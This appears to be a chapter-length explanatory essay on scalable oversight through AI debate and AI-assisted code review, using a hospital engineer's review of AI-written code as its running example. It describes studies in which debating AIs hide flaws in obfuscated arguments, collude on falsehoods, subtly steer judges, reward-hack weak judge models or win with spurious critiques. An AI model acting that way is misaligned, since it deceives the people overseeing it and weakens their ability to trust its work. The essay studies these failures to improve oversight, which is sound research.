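For example, the question might be where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one of them has no argument left that would change the judge's mind.

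The judge hears nothing about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. The possible arguments and replies form an enormous tree, and a debate follows just one branch. Irving and colleagues compare judging a debate to watching two professionals play Go. An amateur can't evaluate their moves, but she can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

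The proposal depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, an AI trained to win will do best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim is true in a given setting.

They also see no need to run the debate after training, so the person who uses an answer may never have judged a debate. The judges could be contractors who worked for the AI company a year before the hospital engineer received her forty thousand lines. But the hospital could hold a debate about this particular change with the engineer as judge, which is the more interesting case for her responsibility.

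### Halving an argument twenty times

Suppose Alice has worked through a hospital's medicine ledger, which has 1,048,576 entries, and claims that 5,210 vials of a drug are left. Bob says this is wrong. The judge can add two numbers but has no time to read a million entries.

Alice has to state the balance at the halfway point. If her final balance is wrong, then either her halfway balance is also wrong and there is a mistake in the first half, or it is right and there is a mistake in the second. Bob says which half has a mistake, Alice states the balance in the middle of it, and they repeat the process on that half. After ten rounds they are arguing about 1,024 entries, and after twenty, about one. By then Alice has said that there were 3,400 vials before entry 700,001 and 3,460 after it. The judge looks at that entry, sees a delivery of 50 vials, and gives the win to Bob.

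If Alice's figures had all been right, Bob would have ended up disputing a correct entry whichever halves he chose.

The judge's work grows very slowly as the problem gets bigger. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the primes below some large number. If that number has 100 digits, about 330 halvings of the range leave a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime. With the best counting method Irving and colleagues cite, the debaters would need roughly 10^50 steps, more than any computer could ever carry out.

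### What debate could decide in principle

To find out how far this can go, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. By itself, such a program can answer only fairly easy questions. With one AI's help, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a large sudoku.

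With two AIs taking turns, the judge can settle another kind of question, namely whether Alice can choose an opening statement, and then a response to each of Bob's replies, so that the judge ends up agreeing with her whatever Bob says. This is like asking whether the first player in a board game can force a win.

If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, such questions cover everything in a class called PSPACE. It contains all the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. The proof that such questions cover PSPACE takes only a few lines, because theorists already knew how to turn any PSPACE problem into a game of this kind. Most theorists believe PSPACE is far larger than the set of problems the judge could solve alone, though nobody has proved it.

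The result assumes that both AIs play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

A single prover who answers random questions, as in an interactive proof, can also prove anything in PSPACE to a weak verifier. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) argues for using two AIs because single-prover methods work only for tasks with a precise mathematical definition, and the main theorems about them fail when a computation can consult a black box. Human judgment is such a black box, because people can say whether a contract clause is fair but nobody can write down the program they use to decide. With two competing provers, the judge has to consult people only where the provers disagree. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since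 extended single-prover proofs to computations that consult a black box, so a second AI may not always be necessary.

### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many bits, or single yes-or-no entries, of a debate a judge has to look up. In its method, one debater, Alice, writes out her whole calculation as a network of simple operations called gates, each of which turns two bits into one. The other debater, Bob, then names one gate that he says is wrong. Naming one gate out of 1,048,576 takes 20 bits. The judge reads only those 20 bits, the two bits that went into the gate and the one that Alice says came out, for a total of 23.

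More generally, they prove that for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must look up grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The judge cannot manage with many fewer. If she looks up only 19 bits, choosing each based on the ones before, there are at most 524,287 bits she could ever look at, so nearly half the bits of a million-bit question could never affect her verdict.

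The paper's summary says a million-bit question takes about 20 lookups, however complex the problem is. This is slightly optimistic, because the logarithm has a multiplier. If checking the debate took a network with a million cubed gates, the judge would need about 63 lookups. But 63 bits is only about eight letters of text, so the judge would still read very little.

This saves only the judge's time. Alice still has to write out a million values, and Bob has to find the bad one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and they leave open whether the result holds without that assumption or for debates between real language models.

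### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates the two ran with human debaters and human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often make an obfuscated argument, which is split into steps so that it contains a fatal error but neither side can feasibly locate it. They had no fix for this.

In the usual example, an AI called Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two huge primes. Alice and the opposing AI, Bob, both know that the claim is false, because a quick test can show that a number has factors without finding them. Alice divides the range below the number into ten parts and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob has to say which of these ten claims is false. To know that, he would have to find a factor, which is so difficult that a lot of encryption depends on nobody being able to do it.

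The judge has no good way to rule on this. If she sides with Alice whenever Bob can't point to the flaw, Alice can win with false claims. If she sides with Bob when he says there must be a flaw somewhere, he can defeat any true claim by saying the same.

The same situation could easily arise with code. A reviewing AI might have good statistical grounds to think that forty thousand lines from this system contain a serious bug, but not know where it is.

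### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) avoid obfuscation by having Alice write out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob can find a bad step by going through them all, and the judge checks only the step he points to. They call this doubly-efficient debate, because the judge has little to do and an honest AI needs only slightly more computing power than it would take to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited power. The debaters and the judge can also question a fresh copy of either AI that hasn't seen the rest of the debate, which makes it harder for a liar to stay consistent.

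Human judgments vary, and the protocol allows for this. Suppose a researcher asks Alice to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out studies with clear flaws. Alice leaves one out and predicts that three quarters of people would agree that it is flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks a number of people whether they agree. Alice wins if the share who do is close enough to three quarters.

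The number of people the judge has to ask doesn't depend on the length of the argument. It grows with the square of a number K, which measures how far the final answer can shift when people's judgments shift slightly. Even if K is only 1, the published protocol requires millions of answers to the disputed question. The theorem then guarantees only that Alice wins at least 60 percent of the time when she is right and at most 40 percent when she is wrong, though repeating the debate widens the gap. A practical version could presumably manage with far fewer answers.

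A bigger drawback is that the full argument has to exist in a form people could check given enough time. For code, this means documenting how and why every piece works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The documentation for the engineer's forty thousand lines would probably be much longer than the code. The method can still handle a decision that is superhuman only because people don't have time to check it. But if no person could check the AI's reasoning, however long they spent, Alice has no suitable argument to write out.

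### A prover and an estimator

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the short debates and give Bob an easier task. (They published a first version in 2025, and the revision of July 2026 corrects an error in its main theorem.) The two AIs now have different roles:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how probable it is that each subclaim is true.
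3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They do the same with that subclaim, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice earns a reward only if she correctly says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the reward grows with the size of his error. Bob loses whatever she gains. In the last round, the protocol measures Bob's error against the human's verdict. In earlier rounds, it compares his probability for a claim with the probability implied by those he gave for its parts.

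Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither AI can tell which. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 in the other. On average she gains nothing, and she does no better by saying it is too high. Bob can still rate the whole claim as false, because he knows one of its parts is false. He no longer has to find the flaw, but his probabilities must reflect his uncertainty about where it is.

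Bob can also undermine a true claim by casting a little doubt on each part. The protocol therefore needs stable arguments, in which small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong.

For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To overturn that majority, at least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong. If each has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that a quarter of them are wrong is at most 4 percent, so ρ is 4. A chain of a hundred steps that must all hold is far less stable. If each step has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, there could always be exactly one wrong step, so the conclusion would always fail and ρ would be 100.

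Mathematical proofs are chains of this kind, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply formal proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument. Dosing software looks similar, since one wrong unit is enough to harm a patient. Alice would have to make her case for the code more stable by supplying many overlapping tests, so that it doesn't depend on any one of them.

The main theorem has two parts, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest Alice can expect a certain minimum reward whatever Bob does, provided that she has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim in it. Soundness means that, whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that stops her from gaining much by giving wrong answers, even if her arguments are obfuscated or unstable. The protocol rejects a true claim when the only arguments for it are unstable, but this is at least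 a safer mistake than accepting a false claim.

Stability also affects how long training takes. Suppose each claim splits into ten subclaims, five levels deep. In ordinary recursive debate, if Bob picks subclaims at random, he would find a single hidden flaw about once in 100,000 debates. If ρ is 4, the prover-estimator version gives a useful signal after about a thousand debates.

The theorem has important limits. Its bound on the size of Bob's strategy grows very quickly with the number of subclaims, and with ten of them it already includes a factor of about a billion. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but it constructs that strategy using the correct answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find it some other way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove only that the rewards favour correct answers on average over many debates, not that the judge will reach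 the right verdict in every debate.

### The library version

Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain recursive debate with a case much like the engineer's, in which one AI writes a large code change and another reviews it. Suppose it is the hospital's change. The reviewer claims that one function gives the wrong result for a particular patient. The coder goes through the function line by line to show that the result is right. The reviewer picks out a line that calls a library (ready-made code the function relies on) and says the library doesn't do what the coder claims. The coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the hospital's servers run a different version from the one documented.

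The engineer can settle this in a minute or two by looking up the version number. She doesn't have to understand the rest of the change.

If the version is different, she knows that the coder's defence has failed. She doesn't yet know that the function is wrong, because the two versions may treat this patient the same way. But she can reject the change for a reason she understands and can explain to others.

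If the version is the same, she knows that this objection fails. Everything else she believes about the forty thousand lines depends on the debaters. She trusts that the reviewer was good enough to find a serious fault if there was one, and that it would have raised that fault instead of arguing about a library. She trusts that it was trying to win and had not settled into cooperating with the coder. She also accepts everything that neither AI disputed. (If she rejects a change, she relies on the coder as well, since a poor defence can lose the case for good code.)

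So when she approves the change after a debate, she may have warrant for it, but she understands very little of it. The warrant depends on how good the reviewer is. Irving and colleagues suggest using two copies of the same model, so that neither debater is stronger. But if the coder missed a fault because of a gap in its training, the reviewer will probably miss it too.

A judge may not need to know what the words in the last step of a debate mean. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which both AIs accept that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. One AI, Alice, then denies that the free functor is unique. Somebody who has never heard of a functor can see that Alice has contradicted herself and can rule against her with good reason. Irving and colleagues expect this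 example to make readers uneasy, and they leave it to experiments to show whether people can actually judge such disputes.

Even when the verdict is right, the debate can influence the judge in other ways. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater usually has many ways to win and can choose among them for some other purpose. In their model of doubly-efficient debate, Alice shifts her probability estimates by amounts too small to make her lose. These shifts carry information about something the judge never asked about, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. At the hospital, the coding AI might say nothing false and win every debate it deserves to win, while choosing examples that make it look more reliable with children's doses than it is. The engineer would then be mistaken about what the system can do, which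 clause (a) of the tracing condition requires her to understand.

### When the AI knows more than the judge

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that the theory of debate misidentifies the AI's advantage by treating the AI as a much more powerful computer than the judge. All physical computers probably face much the same limits, so even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest problems in PSPACE. When an AI seems to solve such a problem, as AlphaFold does when it predicts the shapes of proteins, it has probably learned something that people don't know about the cases that occur in nature.

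The point about computing power applies mostly to the 2018 paper, since neither doubly-efficient nor prover-estimator debate needs an honest AI that can solve PSPACE problems. Debate can also sometimes work when an AI knows more than the judge. Irving and colleagues proposed testing this with a picture of a cat or a dog that the debaters can see and the judge can't. If one debater lies about the colour of the animal's eye, the other can reveal a single pixel to the judge, which works because neither debater can fake the pixel.

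However, a debate about what an AI has learned from data may not end in something the judge can check, like a pixel. Suppose the coding AI lowered a dose for frail patients because such patients did badly on the usual dose in millions of records. If the hospital has those records, the AIs can argue about the average outcome by dividing the patients into smaller and smaller groups, until they disagree about one patient whose file the engineer can read. If the knowledge exists only in the AI's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, the engineer has no patient file to check.

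Lechner and colleagues also ask how debaters learn what the right answers are. In their model, the debaters face a series of questions without knowing the judge's standard, which they can learn about only from her verdicts. For some problems, debaters who each try to win never learn to answer correctly, while debaters who work together learn after a fixed number of mistakes, because they can choose arguments in order to learn from the verdict. This is a difficulty for debate, which relies on opposition to expose lies. As Irving and colleagues noted, AIs that are rewarded together could agree on a consistent set of falsehoods.

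Wrong verdicts can also do more harm in debate than wrong labels do in ordinary machine learning, where k wrong labels add roughly k mistakes. Lechner and colleagues show that for some problems on which the best debaters would otherwise make at most d mistakes, k wrong verdicts force them to make a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. If d is ten and the judge gets one verdict in twenty wrong, the debaters could give the wrong answer to about half of the questions.

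## Do human judges reach the right answer when AIs debate?

Researchers test whether lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. They take questions they know the answers to, have two debaters argue for different answers, and count how often a judge picks the right one. A judge who guesses between the two answers is right half the time.

Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer and the judge questions it. The researchers assign the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50 percent, which makes consultancy easy to beat. In ordinary use, an AI like the hospital's coding AI isn't instructed to be wrong half the time, and someone who always trusted an AI that is right in 90 percent of cases would score 90 percent.

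### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

In the first experiments, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people debate hard reading-comprehension questions in one or two turns, and the judges did not become significantly more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the debaters could read the story and the judge couldn't. Judges were also more accurate with skilled human debaters than with AI debaters, but less accurate with skilled human consultants than with AI consultants.

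In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), AIs did all the debating. Two copies of a model argued for three rounds about a science-fiction story several thousand words long, and the judge saw at most 900 words of argument. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text. The researchers told the judges to trust only those. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time with debate, 78 percent with consultancy and 60 percent with only the question and the two answers. Weaker models acting as judges scored 76, 54 and 48 percent.

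Khan and colleagues also had each AI write several versions of its argument and submit the most persuasive one. The model judges then became more accurate with debate and less accurate with consultancy. This result supports the claim that lying is harder, at least when the liar's opponent can produce quotations that the judge knows are genuine.

Debate probably owes much of this success to the story being hidden from the judge. A debater who quotes the right sentence gives her a fact she couldn't get any other way, just as revealing a pixel settles a dispute about a picture. The hospital engineer is partly in the same position, because a debater could show her the ten lines that matter. But quoting lines won't help where she can't follow the methods they use.

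Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the debate experiments to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, using models weaker than the debaters as judges. When they assigned the consultant's answer at random, debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. But when no information was hidden from the judge, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone. Debate also had no consistent overall advantage over open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it prefers.

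### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest test with people and no hidden text, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement per pair.

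Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that people have built supersonic aircraft or that they haven't. The researchers made sure that about half of them started with the false one. Participants then chose between two specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded exploratory research and then gave up on it. Next they read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in which each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. The debaters' only advantage over the participants was greater knowledge of the subject.

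Carro and colleagues collected usable answers from 507 people across five experiments. The main results were:

| What the judges did | Number | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one AI (consultancy) | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, answered the same question again | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, answered a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
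| Majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote of three, weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement for people who answered the same question again is statistically significant, as are the improvements for both kinds of vote.

The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, so some of its gain could be a return to normal after an unlucky start. But the individual changes of mind suggest that debate also helped people find the right answer. Of the 54 people who were wrong before the debate, 19 switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one. With consultancy, people switched in both directions at about the same rate: 16 of the 39 who were wrong switched to the right answer, and 18 of the 41 who were right switched to the wrong one.

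Even so, the judges got only 53 out of 92 right after the debate, and guessing would do at least that well about 9 percent of the time. Those who had started with the false general belief were right 44 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. If the engineer judged no better, a debate would give her very little justification for approving the change.

A judge's confidence might be somewhat useful. Among people who judged alone after a debate, those who were at least 75 percent confident were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the whole group. A hospital could act only on confident verdicts and send the rest for further review. Confidence is a bad guide after consultancy, though, because it rose from 57 to 73 percent while accuracy fell slightly.

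The voting results look best, but they need careful reading because the groups never actually voted together. Carro and colleagues formed them afterwards from people who had read the same debate, including people from experiments in which the judges went on to discuss it. In one of those experiments, people were already right 63 percent of the time after reading the debate and before discussing it, so much of the difference between 57.6 and 65.3 percent may come from who was in the sample. Discussion barely changed their accuracy, which was 62 percent afterwards, but raised their average confidence from 66 to 71 percent.

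Another reason for caution is that the researchers wrote the statements and no specialist checked them. Some are debatable. One of the general statements classed as true is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, which depends a good deal on what counts as an organ. The debaters also argued for fixed statements, whereas an AI that could choose which falsehood to defend might pick one that people find especially easy to believe.

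### A question that nobody debated

People who understand something can apply it to new cases. Carro and colleagues came close to testing this with the 89 people who read a debate about one question and then answered another on the same topic. For instance, someone might read about American policy on supersonic flight and then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial or a test flight.

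These people were right 50.6 percent of the time before the debate and 58.4 percent after it. This is weak evidence for Carro and colleagues' claim that the benefit of debate transfers to related questions. The two percentages come from different questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much people improved. The relevant test compares the 58.4 percent with guessing, and the result is not significant (p = 1.0 after correction for the number of tests). The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 67 percent.

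They also point out that 58.4 percent is almost the same as the 57.6 percent for people who answered the debated question. But with groups this small, the true difference could be about 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other. Neither figure is clearly better than guessing, so their similarity doesn't show that anything transferred.

Even a clear success on this test would show only modest understanding. Anyone who learns from the debate that supersonic passenger planes used to fly can guess that the accident involved one, without knowing why the planes flew or why they stopped. The engineer might learn from a debate that the hospital runs a different version of a library, and work out that other functions using the library could fail too. This would be useful, but she still wouldn't know why the new code calculates doses the way it does.

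### What the judge already believes

People usually have an opinion before they hear a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. Each person judged several claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated the claims and could cite sources, and the judges could question them.

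Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. People with mainstream views and sceptics each gained about seven points from debate. Rahman and colleagues report a 15.2-point advantage for debate over consultancy among people with mainstream views. This compares their final scores, and about half of the gap arose because consultancy made them less accurate. The same gap for sceptics was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

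Consultancy did the most damage when a judge was right and the consultant argued that she was wrong. In about half of the 140 sessions where this happened, the judge ended up with the wrong answer. In debates, a second AI defended the right answer, and judges abandoned correct beliefs much less often. An opposing AI may matter most to people who are unsure, since *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AIs persuaded such people equally well of true and false claims.

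Unlike the judges in these experiments, the engineer knows which side the coding AI is on, since it wrote the change. She also knows that it usually writes good code. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied how this kind of knowledge affects judges. The questions covered law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and people were told that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75 percent of the questions, so anyone who always accepted its answer would get that score.

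In Recchia and colleagues' first study, 192 people talked to the AI about four questions each. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, still below the AI's own accuracy. Half of them had first read an argument for each answer, much like a one-round debate. This gave them no reliable overall advantage, but they were right more often than the other participants when the AI was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, such arguments could help the engineer, who needs help mainly with the rare bad change.

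In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about twenty minutes of online research per question. They first saw the AI's answer and reasoning, and half also got an AI-written list of things to look up. Both groups were right about 74 percent of the time, so the list didn't help. After the research, people were more confident in the AI's answers than before, even when those answers were wrong. Ten other people who did the same research without AI scored 73 percent, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers.

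Recchia and colleagues suggest that people who found support for any of the AI's claims became more confident in its conclusion. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The engineer could easily do the same. If she checks the library's documentation and finds that the coding AI quoted it correctly, she may trust the other forty thousand lines a little more, although she has learned almost nothing about them.

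### Models as judges

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a weaker AI model as the judge. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from models, with mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, which might be chance, and that of Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 percent. Accuracy changed little for most of the other models.

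These models already knew many of the answers, so the researchers also instructed some to hold a false general belief. With such a belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13 percent of the time before the debates and 8 percent after, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 4 to 20 percent. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave them good reasons. The results may partly show which instruction each model gave more weight to.

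Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation of when debate helps a model judge. In their debates, one AI solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle, another says whether it agrees, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is right. They compare this with open consultancy, where the consultant argues for the answer it chose, which is a fairer baseline than making it defend an assigned answer. Debate helped in three of the five model combinations they tried, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions.

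In those three cases, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For code, the judge might work through an input that the critic claimed would break the program. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but checking objections probably matters for the engineer too. She gains much more from an objection if she looks up the version number herself than if she only notes that the reviewer objected.

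Elasky and his co-authors also found that rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference. A hospital might therefore do almost as well with one good critique and enough time to check it as with a long debate.

### Training with debate

In all the experiments so far, the AIs debated without training that rewarded them for winning. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) added such training. In ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model writes solutions and a judge model scores them. If the judge is weak, the model can learn to write wrong solutions that the judge scores highly, which is called reward hacking. Its scores then go up while its answers get worse.

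Kenton and colleagues trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems with a smaller model as the judge. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which earned more reward when the judge favoured the solution less. With ordinary training, the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the model's accuracy peaked and then fell. With debate, both the judge and the model stayed accurate for much longer.

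Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with debate and 72.6 percent without it. It reached 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded the model directly for correct answers, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without debate and training on known answers. With debate, accuracy also held up as training continued. This matters more than the two-point gain, because when nobody knows the right answers, they can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

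This success required a limit on the length of critiques. In early runs without one, the critic wrote more and more and soon won nearly every debate, because the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved the problem, but it also stops the critic from properly explaining a complicated mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that an AI trained by debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless a safeguard like this prevents it. In related work that they cite, L. Wells and colleagues found that debate training made solutions more accurate but also taught the critic to win with spurious objections.

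Adding a round in which the model answered the critic made up for a weaker judge. So later rounds may be useful in training even if they add little when a judge reads a single finished debate.

These results are limited evidence about human judges. Long critiques fooled the judge model, but a person might stop reading them. Models have often seen the answers, or something close to them, during training. In Carro and colleagues' study, the same kind of debate helped the human judges but not most of the models. Model judges are useful for finding what might go wrong, and companies may well use them in training because people can't give enough verdicts. But if a model judges the debate about the hospital's software, the engineer hasn't followed even the debate's last step, and her warrant depends on how reliable the judge model is.

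### Testing whether the judge understands

These experiments score judges, human or AI, on whether they give the right answer. That is a reasonable test of whether debate provides warrant, but a person can be right without understanding why. In 72 cases in Recchia and colleagues' first study, a participant gave the right answer although the AI had originally given the wrong one. In 20 of them, the AI had simply supported the right answer this time. In another 40, people caught the AI contradicting itself, combined its replies to different questions, or did both. A contradiction is a good reason to distrust an answer, but it doesn't explain why the other answer is right.

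Researchers already collect some of the data needed to test judges' understanding. Rahman and colleagues asked every judge to justify her verdict in writing. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges and kept 21, partly based on the quality of their explanations, but did not use the explanations to measure what the judges had learned from debate. Specialists could grade such explanations without knowing whether the verdict was right, so that judges would get no credit for lucky guesses.

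The judges would also have to answer questions about new cases, chosen so that knowing the verdict or one general fact isn't enough. The engineer might have to say what dose the disputed function would give a 20-kilogram child. She should also be able to say what would change her mind, for example whether the reviewer's objection would still stand if the hospital updated the library.

Her answers would mean little without comparison groups. One group should learn only the verdict, to show how well people do on the test without reading any arguments. Another should read a plain explanation as long as the debate, because a debate might teach people less than ordinary documentation does. And since a debate follows only one branch of the argument, the test should also cover parts of the code that the debaters never mentioned.

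## Does AI help with evaluation inform human reviewers or persuade them?

In AI-assisted evaluation, one model does the work, a person judges it, and another model helps her by writing critiques, finding evidence or answering her questions. Unlike debate, where two AIs compete for the judge's verdict, this method doesn't need an opposing model. The hospital engineer could ask a helper model what might be wrong with the forty thousand lines and then check each suspected fault herself.

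A model that is good at explaining a real fault may be just as good at arguing for something false. If the engineer approves more changes with its help, she may have learned to recognise sound code or only become easier to satisfy.

### Recursive reward modelling

The general scheme behind this kind of help comes from Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind, who published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). In ordinary reward modelling, people rate a system's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the system towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. This works only if people can rate the outputs. The recursive version, which the survey *AI Alignment* also describes, extends it to harder work:

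1. People train an AI on a task that they can judge without help.
2. They use this AI to help them judge a harder task, and train a new AI on those judgments.
3. The new AI helps them judge a harder task still, and so on.

For example, people might first train an AI to identify which lines of a program a given test runs, and anyone could check its answers. They could use that AI to help judge whether a set of tests is thorough, and then train an AI to write thorough tests. They could use those tests to judge whole programs.

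A mistake at one level affects the judgments used to train the next. If the AI that helps with tests has learned to make poor tests look thorough, people will reward programs that pass them. The scheme therefore depends on AI help improving people's judgments at every level.

### Sandwiching

Nobody can measure this directly on superhuman decisions, because nobody has the right answers. Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021 as a way around this problem. Researchers choose a model that is better at a task than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts do the task with the model's help, and the researchers score their answers against the experts'.

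*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported the first trial. Participants chatted with an unreliable language model about exam questions from many subjects and long stories that they had little time to read. They did substantially better with the model than without it, and substantially better than the model did alone.

A reanalysis by Recchia and colleagues makes the result look less encouraging. On the exam questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They may have talked longer about harder questions. But Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. A person with a model can outscore either one alone this way, without evaluating any of the model's arguments. This advantage shrinks as models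 improve, because people then rarely know something the model doesn't.

### Critics that find bugs and invent them

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that human writers had added to mislead readers. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. However, even large models may have had relevant knowledge that their critiques left out, so a critique with no serious objections is weak evidence that a summary is sound.

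In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to critique code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, so that the faults were known, and to check that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. The programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and training rewarded CriticGPT for the kind they preferred. It then caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code.

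CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and flagged trivial problems much more often than people did. Reviewers who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, though still more than reviewers who worked without it. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer read the critique and, in 24 percent of cases, agreed that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second reviewers rated such answers that poorly only 6 percent of the time. CriticGPT probably found many real faults. But nobody had planted bugs in these answers, so we can't tell from this comparison how often reviewers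 agreed with a wrong critique.

As in a debate, an objection the engineer can check may give her a reason she understands for rejecting a change. If the critic finds nothing, she gains at most some justification for approving it, and the strength of that justification depends on how often the critic misses faults in code like this. McAleese and colleagues tested mostly short pieces of code and did not study bugs spread over many lines, as a fault in forty thousand lines easily could be.

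### Discrimination and acceptance

AI help informs a reviewer if it leads her to accept more true claims and fewer false ones. If it only persuades her, she accepts more of both. This table uses invented numbers to show four ways of reviewing 1,000 code changes, of which 900 are sound and 100 are faulty.

| Reviewer (invented numbers) | Sound changes approved | Faulty changes approved | Correct verdicts | Faulty share of approvals |
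|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works without help | 630 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 69% | 6.0% |
| Has persuasive help | 810 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 83% | 9.0% |
| Has informative help | 810 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 89% | 2.4% |
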